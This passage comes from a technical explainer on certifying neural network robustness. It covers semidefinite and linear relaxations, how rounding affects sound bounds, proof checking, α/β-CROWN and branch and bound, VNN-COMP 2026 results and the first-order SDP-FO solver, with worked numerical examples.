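Neither of these gaps can be negative, so they can only raise the bound. This can leave a robust input uncertified, but it can never produce a certificate for a vulnerable one. Numerical error can have either sign, and only it can make a certificate false. For example, taking the value 4 at the infeasible point (2, 2) as the bound gives an error of −1.236 relative to the repaired bound.

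Dathathri and colleagues measured the solver gap and the relaxation gap on ten images and a small MNIST network, using an interior-point solver to find the relaxation's optimum. On average, the solver gap was 0.10 and the relaxation's optimum exceeded the attack's value by 0.80. The second figure overstates the relaxation gap if the attack missed the worst input, and ten images on one network is a small sample, but most of the looseness in this test came from the relaxation.

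### Why eigenvalue estimates err on the unsafe side

The repair requires the smallest eigenvalue of S, which is the smallest value of vᵀSv over all vectors v of length one. For large matrices, solvers use iterative methods such as the Lanczos algorithm, which uses S only to multiply vectors. It searches a growing set of vectors and returns the smallest value of vᵀSv it has found.

Any single vector gives a value at or above the true minimum, so apart from rounding error the estimate is never too negative. An inaccurate estimate makes the shift too small and the bound too low. At the point (2, 2), a search that stopped at v = (0.6, 0.8) would return −0.32. Shifting by 0.32 gives (2.32, 2.32) and a bound of 4.64, which is false.

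The most direct remedy is a full eigenvalue decomposition, which computes all the eigenvalues by a non-iterative method. Dathathri and colleagues use Lanczos while optimising and a full decomposition for every bound they report. The decomposition took 5 minutes on a convolutional network, where Lanczos took a fraction of a second, and 2 hours on a generative model. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, the bounds from the two methods differed by 0.14 on average, nearly a quarter of the 0.60 gap between certificate and attack, so an input with a Lanczos bound of −0.1 could easily lose its certificate in the final check.

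A full decomposition also needs the whole matrix in memory, which the rest of the algorithm avoids. In double precision, the matrix takes about 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 activations and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Researchers call the decomposition "exact", but it runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the paper gives no bound on its rounding error. I expect that error to be tiny in double precision, but the repair multiplies it by half the matrix size.

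One method solves this problem with a rigorous error bound. It takes an estimate of the smallest eigenvalue of S, picks a number s slightly below it, and computes a Cholesky factorisation S − sI ≈ HHᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. HHᵀ is positive semidefinite even if rounding has made H slightly wrong. Let E be the difference between HHᵀ and S − sI. By Weyl's theorem, the corresponding eigenvalues of these two matrices differ by at most the norm of E, so the smallest eigenvalue of S is at least s minus that norm.

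In the example, s = −0.62 works. The matrix S + 0.62I has determinant 0.0044, the factorisation exists, and the bound is 5.24. But s = −0.618 fails because the determinant is then about −0.00008. The true eigenvalue is −0.61803…, and rounding it to three decimals made the shift slightly too small. The point (2.618, 2.618) in the table is therefore slightly infeasible, and a careful program would have rounded both coordinates up to 2.619.

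Interval arithmetic makes that care automatic. It stores each number as a pair of endpoints and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up after every operation, so the exact result always lies between them. A program can do the optimisation in ordinary arithmetic and use intervals only for the final bound. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), a paper on stability proofs for dynamical systems, uses a rule that suits certification well. Ordinary floating-point results are enough to reject a candidate, but accepting one requires bounds rounded outward.

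Some iterative methods give a safe bound even when they stop early. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses one in a certifier based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The certifier bounds this constant by multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. An earlier certifier estimated these norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the norm from below. The paper instead uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and takes the square root of the sum of squared entries. That quantity is never below the spectral norm.

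For the matrix M, whose spectral norm is 2.6180, one step of power iteration from the vector (1, 0) gives an underestimate of 2.236. Gram iteration starts at 2.646 and gives 2.6183 after one step, both overestimates. The point (y, y) is dual feasible only if y is at least the spectral norm, and it then gives a bound of 2y. Doubling the power-iteration estimate therefore gives a false bound, 4.47, while doubling the Gram estimate after one step gives a valid one, 5.237.

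### Rigorous bounds from any solver's output

Mathematicians, notably Christian Jansson, worked out how to get rigorous bounds for semidefinite programs well before anyone applied such programs to neural networks. Chaykin's thesis (2009), *Verification of Semidefinite Optimization Problems with Application to Variational Electronic Structure Calculation*, describes the approach. An ordinary solver runs first, and a separate program then turns its approximate answer into a bound that accounts for every rounding error.

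The main theorem accepts any vector y at all, feasible or not. Restated for a maximisation, it says that if S has no eigenvalue below −d, with d at least 0, and no feasible n × n matrix X has an eigenvalue above r, then

maximum ≤ b₁y₁ + … + bₘyₘ + n·d·r.

This generalizes the eigenvalue repair. Knowing the trace of X helps, since n·r can overestimate it. In the two-variable example, r is 2 and the theorem gives 6.47 at the point (2, 2). The trace of X is also at most 2, and using that bound in place of n·r gives 5.236 again. When there is no finite r, Chaykin's algorithm solves slightly altered problems until S is provably positive semidefinite. Network certification doesn't have this problem because its neurons always have bounds.

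Chaykin tested the method on SDPLIB, a standard collection of 92 semidefinite programs, and could process 91 of them. The rigorous dual-side bound was finite for 89, and the other two have no feasible dual point. Primal-side bounds were much harder to get and were infinite for the ill-posed problems, but certification needs only the dual side. The extra step is worth taking because, on some difficult problems in these tests, the solver returned primal and dual values that violated weak duality, so at least one of the two points was infeasible.

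Computing the dual-side bound added 0.27 seconds to a 159-second solve on one control problem, but 1,281 seconds to a 131-second solve on one large graph problem. I suspect large verification problems resemble the graph problem more than the control problem, because they too involve eigenvalues of a very large matrix.

Recent work on Lipschitz certifiers suggests that careful double-precision arithmetic can be much faster than exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues ran Gram iteration in exact fractions and proved their code correct with the program verifier Dafny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran the same iteration in double precision with a proven bound on the accumulated rounding error. This cut the computation for a CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds, and each layer's bound agreed with the exact-fraction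 version to about ten digits.

### The network rounds too

The network's arithmetic matters as well as the solver's. The relaxation describes a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point, so even a correct proof about the real-number network may not hold for the deployed one. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this early on in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

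Murray's tests showed that a loose certifier doesn't always have enough slack to absorb the rounding. For normally trained networks, certificates failed only at perturbation sizes far too small to matter, but some failed at ordinary sizes when an adversary had chosen the network's weights.

Even the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries use different orders, sometimes from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that soundness for the real-number model of a network does not imply soundness for the deployed network. Every verifier they tested failed at least one of their tests. They expect any practical remedy to require strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a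 fixed order of operations.

Murray offers a partial remedy for networks that follow standard floating-point rules. The method bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires that much extra margin before it certifies. For single-precision networks, this lowered verified accuracy from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent on MNIST and from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure recovered to 27.52 per cent when the method also used measurements from a double-precision run of the network. For networks that themselves run in double precision, the extra margin did not reduce verified accuracy.

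In principle, the same correction would work for a semidefinite bound. If the dual bound on the logit difference is −0.5, and rounding provably changes that difference by less than 0.5 anywhere in the ball, the certificate also holds for the deployed network. A solver that stops as soon as its bound crosses zero leaves no margin for rounding error, so it would be better to continue until the bound is below zero by the required margin.

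Another option is to check the network's code with a general software verifier that models each floating-point operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that such tools do not scale well to large networks.

### Checking the proof instead of the solver

A verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and proving it free of bugs is almost impossible. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue that verifiers should output a proof that a small, separate program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker.

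A feasible dual point is already a proof of this kind, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) lists it as one of four types of evidence that verifiers produce. For a linear program, the checker confirms that the multipliers are non-negative, combines the constraints and compares the result with the claimed bound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this takes time linear in the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Exact fractions can represent multipliers such as one third, which has no exact binary form.

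A semidefinite proof must also show that S is positive semidefinite. At the point (3, 2), the single square (x₁ − x₂)² shows this, and anyone can expand it by hand. For a network, the checker would have to verify a factorisation of a large matrix, and the computation required grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's size.

Proof checking has advanced furthest for exact verifiers. The verifier Marabou splits the problem into cases and shows that each one is impossible. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), checking its proofs requires only a tree of cases and the Farkas lemma, which says that contradictory linear inequalities can always be combined into one that is plainly false, such as 0 ≥ 1. These proofs can be very long, so *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that aren't needed for the final argument. Its best algorithm shrank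 proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average. For bound propagation, *TorchLean* (2026) rechecks the bounds inside the proof assistant Lean.

Checking a certificate always leaves something to trust. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) rechecks its certificates with outward rounding and lists what a reader must still trust, including the checker's own code and the assumed accuracy of library functions such as the exponential. That accuracy was measured but not proved.

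### A scale of guarantees

Solvers for certification differ in what a user may conclude if they stop at an arbitrary moment.

| Guarantee | What holds when the solver stops | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid at every step | The current bound is sound, but may be far above the relaxation's optimum | Dual methods that keep every point feasible, or repair it using a proven eigenvalue bound |
| Valid and within a known factor | The bound is sound, and after a stated number of steps a theorem limits the solver gap | Multiplicative-weights methods |
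| Valid only after a final check | Numbers from the run prove nothing until a separate computation confirms one | Lanczos followed by a full decomposition; factorised methods with an optimality check |
| Statistical | The bound is sound with a stated probability | Lanczos from a random starting vector, with a high-confidence error bound |

These descriptions assume exact arithmetic. A solver in any row of the table may or may not account for rounding error.

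A guarantee that the solver's bound is within a known factor of the optimum limits only the solver gap. How useful it is depends on how close the threshold is to the optimum. In the quadratic example, where the optimum is 5, a bound within 5 per cent of it is at most 5.25. That proves the objective stays below 5.5, but it may not prove that it stays below 5.1.

When even one full decomposition takes too much computation, a solver can still give a bound that holds with high probability. Dathathri and colleagues suggest existing high-confidence bounds for Lanczos for such networks, although they did not need them. The probability is over the algorithm's random starting vector, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the network and the input. However, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of bounds. Certifying 1,000 MNIST images involves up to 9,000 bounds, one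 for each wrong class of each image, and a 1 per cent chance of failure in each would allow up to 90 false bounds on average. A user who wants all the certificates to hold with 99 per cent probability has to reduce each bound's chance of failure to about one in a million.

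## Fast dual solvers for linear relaxations

Stopping a solver early with a valid bound first worked on linear relaxations. A single linear program is easy to solve in theory, but certifying a set of test images requires solving a great many. Wong and Kolter (2017) considered this intractable with standard solvers. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, they found a way to bound each program's optimal value without solving the program.

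In papers on these methods, the objective is usually to minimise the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's. This is the earlier verification problem with its sign reversed, so a lower bound above zero is a certificate.

### A dual point from one backward pass

The calculation starts at the output, where the objective is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. To bound the objective from below, the calculation replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's output x has a negative weight, this line is the top edge of its triangle, which has slope u/(u − l).

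If x has a positive weight, use a line through the origin that lies below the ReLU:

x ≥ az, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The objective is now linear in the ReLU inputs. These are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so we can substitute those functions into the objective and repeat the replacement one layer down. At the network's input, a single linear function remains. Its minimum over the l-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

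Each step of the pass multiplies the current weights by the transpose of a weight matrix and then scales each neuron's entry. Backpropagation does the same, with a factor of 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. The pass differs only at undecided ReLUs, where the factor is u/(u − l) for the chord and a for the lower line, so it takes about as long as backpropagation. Wong and Kolter proved that the pass produces a feasible point of the dual of the triangle program for every choice of slopes, so by weak duality the result is a valid bound.

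In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the objective is 2.5 − x₃ − x₄. Both weights are negative, so both ReLUs get their chords, and the objective is at least

2.5 − (z₃/2 + 1) − (z₄/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

This equals the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation, where x₃ + x₄ can reach 3. One pass was enough because no ReLU had a positive weight, so there was no slope to choose.

The pass needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every neuron's input. The same calculation gives l when the objective is that input, and u when the objective is its negative. The verifier computes these bounds for the second layer, uses them to draw the lines needed for the third, and so on. Every layer needs its own backward passes through all earlier layers, so Salman and colleagues say the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

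Other researchers reached the same algorithm without duality, by passing linear upper and lower bounds through the network, a method called bound propagation. Salman and colleagues showed that the two approaches give identical bounds and that the early methods differ mainly in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin and DeepZ give it the same slope as the chord, which is also Wong and Kolter's default. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope for each neuron to keep the line close to the ReLU. If we measure closeness by the area between the two, the best slope is 1 when u > −l and 0 when u < −l.

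Wong and Kolter wanted a bound fast enough to use in training. They trained a convolutional network for MNIST to maximise its own certified margin and proved an error below 5.8 per cent at ε = 0.1. Such training tends to produce networks on which the bound is tight, so the result is weak evidence of how tight the bound is on a verification-agnostic network.

### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

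The slopes are free, so a solver can search for better ones. α-CROWN does this with gradient ascent. Chiu and colleagues describe its treatment of each layer in three steps:

1. Going forward, it computes an interval [l, u] for every number entering the layer's ReLUs, using the bounds already available for the layers before.
2. It replaces each ReLU with a linear bound that holds on that interval, leaving the slope a as a parameter.
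3. Going backward, it substitutes the layer's linear equations and applies the previous layer's bound to the result.

The final bound is a function of all the slopes, and automatic differentiation computes its gradient. The solver moves the slopes along the gradient, resets any that leave the range from 0 to 1, and repeats.

Consider minimising ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1. The expression equals |z|/2, so its true minimum is 0. The ReLU has a positive weight, and the lower line az turns the objective into (a − ½)z, whose minimum over the interval is

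−|a − ½|.

Every slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and a = ½ gives the true minimum. Suppose the solver starts at a = 1, where the bound is −0.5 and the minimum is at z = −1. The derivative of (a − ½)z with respect to a is z, which is negative here, so the solver should lower a. With a step of 0.3, it reaches a = 0.7 and a bound of −0.2, then a = 0.4 and a bound of −0.1. The derivative is now +1, so another step of the same length would return a to 0.7. The steps have to shrink for the solver to converge, but it could stop at any of these values of a and still have a valid bound.

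Fixed rules can miss the best slope. If z ranges from −1 to 2, the chord's slope is ⅔, which gives a bound of −⅙. The line closest to the ReLU by area has slope 1, which gives −½. The best slope is still ½, because it depends on the −z/2 in the objective, which neither rule uses.

Chiu and colleagues show that, on a box of ReLU inputs, some choice of slopes always gives the exact minimum of a weighted sum of ReLUs, so the straight lines lose no precision for a single layer. Precision is lost because the box treats the inputs as independent when they are not. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that the best linear lower bound on the whole network over the permitted inputs would give the exact answer. Finding this bound is intractable, so bound propagation searches only the family of linear functions that the slopes describe.

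In a deep network, the bound contains products of slopes from different layers, so it is no longer a concave function of the slopes. Gradient ascent may then converge to a local optimum, which widens the solver gap.

### Multipliers on the network's equations

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) avoided the non-convexity by starting from the exact problem instead of the triangle relaxation. They let every value in the network vary freely within its known interval. For each of the network's equations, they add to the objective a multiplier times the amount by which the values violate that equation. The values computed from a real input satisfy every equation, so the added terms are zero for them. Therefore, for any choice of multipliers, the minimum over the free values is at most the true minimum.

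That minimum is easy to compute because removing the equations separates each neuron's variables from the others', leaving a one-variable problem with a closed-form solution for each neuron. The bound is concave in the multipliers, so a subgradient method can maximize it. Because the multipliers may take any real value, every iterate is feasible and needs no repair of the kind semidefinite solvers require. The dual approach also covers activation functions such as the sigmoid, and attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels.

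For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give exactly the optimum of the triangle program, so starting from the exact problem does not give a tighter bound.

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) improves the bound at each step on the way to that optimum. The method makes two copies of the number entering each ReLU. One copy belongs to the linear step that produces it and the other to the ReLU that uses it, and the only multipliers are on the requirement that the copies agree. For ReLU(z) − z/2 on [−1, 1], with copies z and z′ and multiplier ρ, the bound is the minimum of

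(ρ − ½)z + ReLU(z′) − ρz′.

For ρ between 0 and 1, the terms in z′ have minimum 0 and the bound is −|ρ − ½|. This is the same formula as before, so in this range the multiplier is α-CROWN's slope. Unlike the slope, the multiplier can also take values outside this range. At ρ = 2, the bound is −2.5, which is loose but valid.

The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues would also separate the ReLU's output x from ReLU(z′), using another multiplier, λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the bound above. At ρ = ½, setting λ = 0 gives a bound of −0.5, whereas decomposition gives the exact answer, 0. The paper proves that, in general, decomposition gives a bound at least as tight as the older dual does with any choice of multipliers.

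A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), lists two solvers for the decomposed problem. Supergradient ascent changes each multiplier in proportion to the disagreement between its two copies. Proximal maximisation also penalises large moves away from the current point, which steadies the steps. Either solver can be stopped at almost any point and still give a valid bound, whereas most earlier methods based on the triangle program must reach the optimum first.

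### The convex relaxation barrier

All of these algorithms approximate the optimum of the same relaxation, so it matters how good that optimum is. Salman and colleagues set out to measure it, and first proved that the triangle program, its dual, and the dual of the exact problem all have the same optimal value. No method that relaxes each activation function separately can do better, however good its solver, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier.

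They then computed the limit by solving linear programs for each image. They solved two for every hidden neuron, to get the tightest intervals the relaxation allows, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they also ran Wong and Kolter's single backward pass and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

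The table gives some of their MNIST results as verified accuracy, in per cent, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | ε | One backward pass | Triangle program solved exactly | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 84.1 |
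| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |

In the third row, solving the relaxation exactly raised verified accuracy by about 10 points, but left it about 46 points below the attack bound. At least 27 of those points are due to the relaxation, because the exact solver certified that many more images. The status of the images that make up the other 18 or so points is unknown, because the exact solver didn't certify them within an hour and the attack didn't break them.

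The same pattern appeared in the largest radius each method could certify, although this test used only ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the attack succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

I think these results show that better solvers can give only limited improvements on verification-agnostic networks. This limit matters much less for networks trained to be verifiable, where one backward pass came within 4 points of the exact solver (last row of the table).

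### Linear constraints beyond the triangle

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of only its single input z. But z is a sum over the previous layer, and a relaxation can use the terms of that sum separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter constraints this way, still for one neuron at a time.

The two-ReLU example shows how much they can help. Over the square, the triangle's chord for x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is x₃ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. Two stronger inequalities also hold:

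x₃ ≤ 1 + x₁ and x₃ ≤ 1 + x₂.

To check them, note that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is convex, so its difference from a linear function is largest at a corner of the square. At the corner (1, 1) both sides equal 2, and at the other three corners x₃ is 0 and the right-hand sides are never negative. The chord is just the average of these two inequalities. In the same way, x₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) satisfies x₄ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to x₃ ≤ 1 + x₂ gives

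x₃ + x₄ ≤ 2,

which is the true maximum. The triangle relaxation gave 3 and the semidefinite relaxation gave 2.41, so on this example a few well-chosen linear constraints are better than both.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, so a solver has to generate them as needed, by searching for one that its current solution violates. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm built on these inequalities gave better results than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

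An active-set solver applies the same idea in the dual, where each inequality has a multiplier. It keeps a small set of inequalities, improves their multipliers by gradient steps, and occasionally adds a violated inequality to the set. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) develops sparse dual solvers of this kind. Leaving an inequality out amounts to setting its multiplier to zero, which is always feasible, so the bound is valid at every stage. The solver can therefore tighten the bound gradually without writing down the full relaxation.

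Other methods constrain several ReLUs jointly, and semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons at once. The barrier doesn't apply to either approach because neither relaxes each activation separately.

### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by dividing the problem instead of tightening the relaxation. It splits an undecided ReLU into two cases, on and off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. If the lower bound is above zero in both cases, the input is certified. Otherwise, the verifier splits any failing case again.

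In the two-ReLU example, the bound before any split is −0.5. When the ReLU producing x₃ is off, the bound rises to 0.5, which verifies that case. When that ReLU is on, the bound stays at −0.5, so the verifier splits the other ReLU as well. Both resulting cases have a bound of 0.5, which completes the proof with three final cases.

The number of cases can grow exponentially, so how far the search gets depends largely on how quickly each case can be bounded. Bound propagation suits this search because a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) uses the decomposed dual for the same purpose.

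Plain bound propagation handles case splits poorly because it can't enforce the condition that defines each case. If we split the earlier example, ReLU(z) − z/2, at zero, the objective in the case z ≥ 0 is z/2. A method that still lets z range from −1 to 1 gets a bound of −½, no better than CROWN's with a slope of 1. With one variable, we could shorten the interval to [0, 1], but in a deep network z depends on many inputs, and the condition z ≥ 0 cuts across the box of allowed inputs at an angle.

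β-CROWN gives the condition a multiplier β ≥ 0 and subtracts βz from the objective. Since z is non-negative in this case, subtracting βz can only lower the objective, so the bound remains valid. The objective becomes (½ − β)z, with a minimum of −|½ − β|, and β = ½ recovers the true minimum of 0. In a network, each split adds one such multiplier to the backward pass, and the solver optimises it together with the slopes.

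### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, such as x₃ ≤ 1 + x₂ above, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any input that could be a counterexample. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to accept general cutting planes, which may involve neurons in different layers. Each cutting plane gets a non-negative multiplier, so the calculation is still a backward pass followed by gradient ascent.

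BICCOS obtains cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search. Let sᵢ be 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, and suppose the search has proved that no counterexample has neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off. The verifier can then add s₃ ≤ s₇ to the remaining cases to exclude that combination. Some inputs may violate this inequality, but the search has already shown that they are safe.

### Results from the 2026 competition

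The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods and won the main track of the 2026 verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance is one property of one network with a time limit, and a tool could solve it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, and a wrong answer cancelled the credit for 15 correct ones.

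| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck also combines bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues conclude that this combination performed best, as it had the year before.

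SuperSimple, which finished ninth, is a useful baseline because it never branches. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers it proved 161, and α,β-CROWN proved 418. The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so this difference probably comes mostly from branching rather than computing power. On CIFAR-100 the counts were 0 and 127, but that comparison is less fair because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the time limit averaged about 100 seconds per instance.

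Networks trained for verifiability can still be hard to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified 66.0 per cent of images on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and 35.5 per cent on one at 8/255. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of all images, and on 14 per cent for the network with the most timeouts. The benchmark was designed to include many of the slow cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances in the competition.

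The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the number of undecided ReLUs is what slows the search. Chiu and colleagues observe that as the perturbation radius grows, the number of undecided ReLUs rises rapidly and the linear relaxation gets looser, which usually makes branching and cutting planes less effective.

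## Solving the semidefinite dual with forward and backward passes

Bound propagation is fast because each step takes about as much computation as a training step, and every step gives a valid bound. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues brought both properties to the semidefinite relaxation with a first-order solver, SDP-FO. It handled convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 activations, roughly ten times the size of the verification-agnostic networks that earlier methods could certify. The objective is again the wrong class's logit minus the right class's, so a certificate needs an upper bound below zero.

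### From the Lagrangian to a smallest eigenvalue

For a ReLU with input z and output x, where x lies between l and u, SDP-FO uses four constraints:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) ≤ 0,  (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

The product x(x − z) needs only an upper limit, because the two linear constraints already keep it from being negative. Each constraint gets a non-negative multiplier (p, q, r and s), and for every neuron the solver adds these terms to the objective:

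px + q(x − z) − rx(x − z) − s(x − l)(x − u).

Each term is zero or positive at the activations that a real input produces. The Lagrangian is the objective plus all these terms, so it is at least as large as the objective at those activations. For every choice of multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian over any set that contains those activations is therefore an upper bound on the objective's value at them.

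Since z is a linear function of the previous layer, no term is worse than quadratic. If x now stands for the vector of all N activations, inputs included, and λ for the list of all multipliers, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½xᵀH(λ)x.

Maximising a quadratic function over a box is still hard in general, so one more relaxation is necessary. The solver rescales every activation to lie between −1 and 1 and adds the constraint xᵢ² ≤ 1, which is redundant because the bounds already imply it. Let v be the vector (1, x), and let M be the matrix with 0 in its top-left corner, g along the rest of its first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Then L = c + ½vᵀMv. Now choose non-negative numbers κ₀, …, κ_N. If diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite,

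½vᵀMv ≤ ½(κ₀ + κ₁x₁² + … + κ_Nx_N²) ≤ ½(κ₀ + … + κ_N).

If it is not, the eigenvalue repair described earlier raises every κᵢ by e, the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue falls below zero. The bound is then

f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½(κ₀ + … + κ_N) + ½(N + 1)e,

with e = 0 when no repair is necessary. SDP-FO minimises f, and its only constraints are that λ and κ are non-negative. A method that had to keep the matrix positive semidefinite would need an expensive projection at every step, whereas SDP-FO only replaces negative multipliers with zero. Dathathri and colleagues proved that the minimum of f equals the optimum of the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues when both use the same quadratic constraints, so the reformulation loses no tightness.

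### Two steps by hand

The function from the earlier minimisation example, ReLU(z) − z/2, is also useful here. Let z lie between −1 and 1, let x = ReLU(z), and maximise x − z/2. This expression equals |z|/2, so the true maximum is ½. Both z and x already lie between −1 and 1.

With λ = 0 and κ = (1.5, 0.5, 1), where the entries belong to the constant, z and x, the matrix diag(κ) − M is

(1.5, 0.5, −1), (0.5, 0.5, 0), (−1, 0, 1),

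row by row. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, so e = 0 and the bound is half of 3, or 1.5. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue is proportional to (1, −1, 1), which corresponds to z = −1 and x = 1. No ReLU produces this pair, but it is the corner of the box where x − z/2 reaches 1.5.

At this pair, x(x − z) equals 2, but the constraint requires it to be at most 0. The subgradient of f with respect to the multiplier r is therefore −2, and a step of length 0.2 raises r from 0 to 0.4. The same step would make p and q negative, so the projection returns them to zero. The bound is still 1.5, but the smallest eigenvalue is now positive, so κ can be lowered. The subgradient for each entry of κ is now ½, so the next step lowers each by 0.1. The matrix stays positive semidefinite and the bound falls to 1.35.

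The bound reaches its minimum of ½ at r = 1 and κ = (½, ½, 0). The steps follow the same pattern on a real network. The eigenvector gives a combination of activations that the current multipliers do not exclude, and the step raises the multipliers on constraints that the combination violates.

### One iteration on a network

Before the first iteration, bound propagation supplies l and u for every neuron. Dathathri and colleagues used either interval arithmetic or the tighter CROWN bounds. Each iteration then has four steps:

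1. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the eigenvector of diag(κ) − M that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Holding that eigenvector fixed, the solver evaluates f and differentiates it with respect to λ and κ. Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating a maximum, guarantees that the result is a valid subgradient when the eigenvector is exact.
3. The solver moves λ and κ against the subgradient.
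4. It replaces any negative entries with zero.

The core of the program is about 100 lines of code, because it relies on automatic differentiation software for most of the computation. This software computes gradients in training by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program. The Lagrangian consists of passes through the network's layers and products of neighbouring activations. Its gradient at x = 0 is g. To multiply H by a vector w, the software differentiates the number wᵀ∇L, which takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass. The solver therefore never forms H or M.

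Lanczos uses only such products, repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix to build its set of search vectors. With k multiplications it stores k vectors of length N + 1, so memory grows linearly with N when k is fixed. For 10,000 activations and 200 multiplications, that is about 2 million numbers, or 16 megabytes in double precision, compared with the 10 petabytes estimated for an interior-point solver.

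Lanczos takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on a large convolutional network, while the full decomposition takes 5 minutes. SDP-FO uses the full decomposition only for the final certificate. Running it at each of the 150,000 steps allowed for a CIFAR-10 network would take more than a year per problem.

A better starting vector can reduce the number of multiplications. The matrix changes little from one iteration to the next, so *Large-scale Binary Quadratic Optimization Using Semidefinite Relaxation and Applications* (2014) starts each Lanczos run from a random combination of the previous matrix's eigenvectors.

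### Initialisation, the extra multiplier and step sizes

A subgradient method with suitably shrinking steps converges to the minimum of f, but it can be very slow. Three choices made SDP-FO usable in practice.

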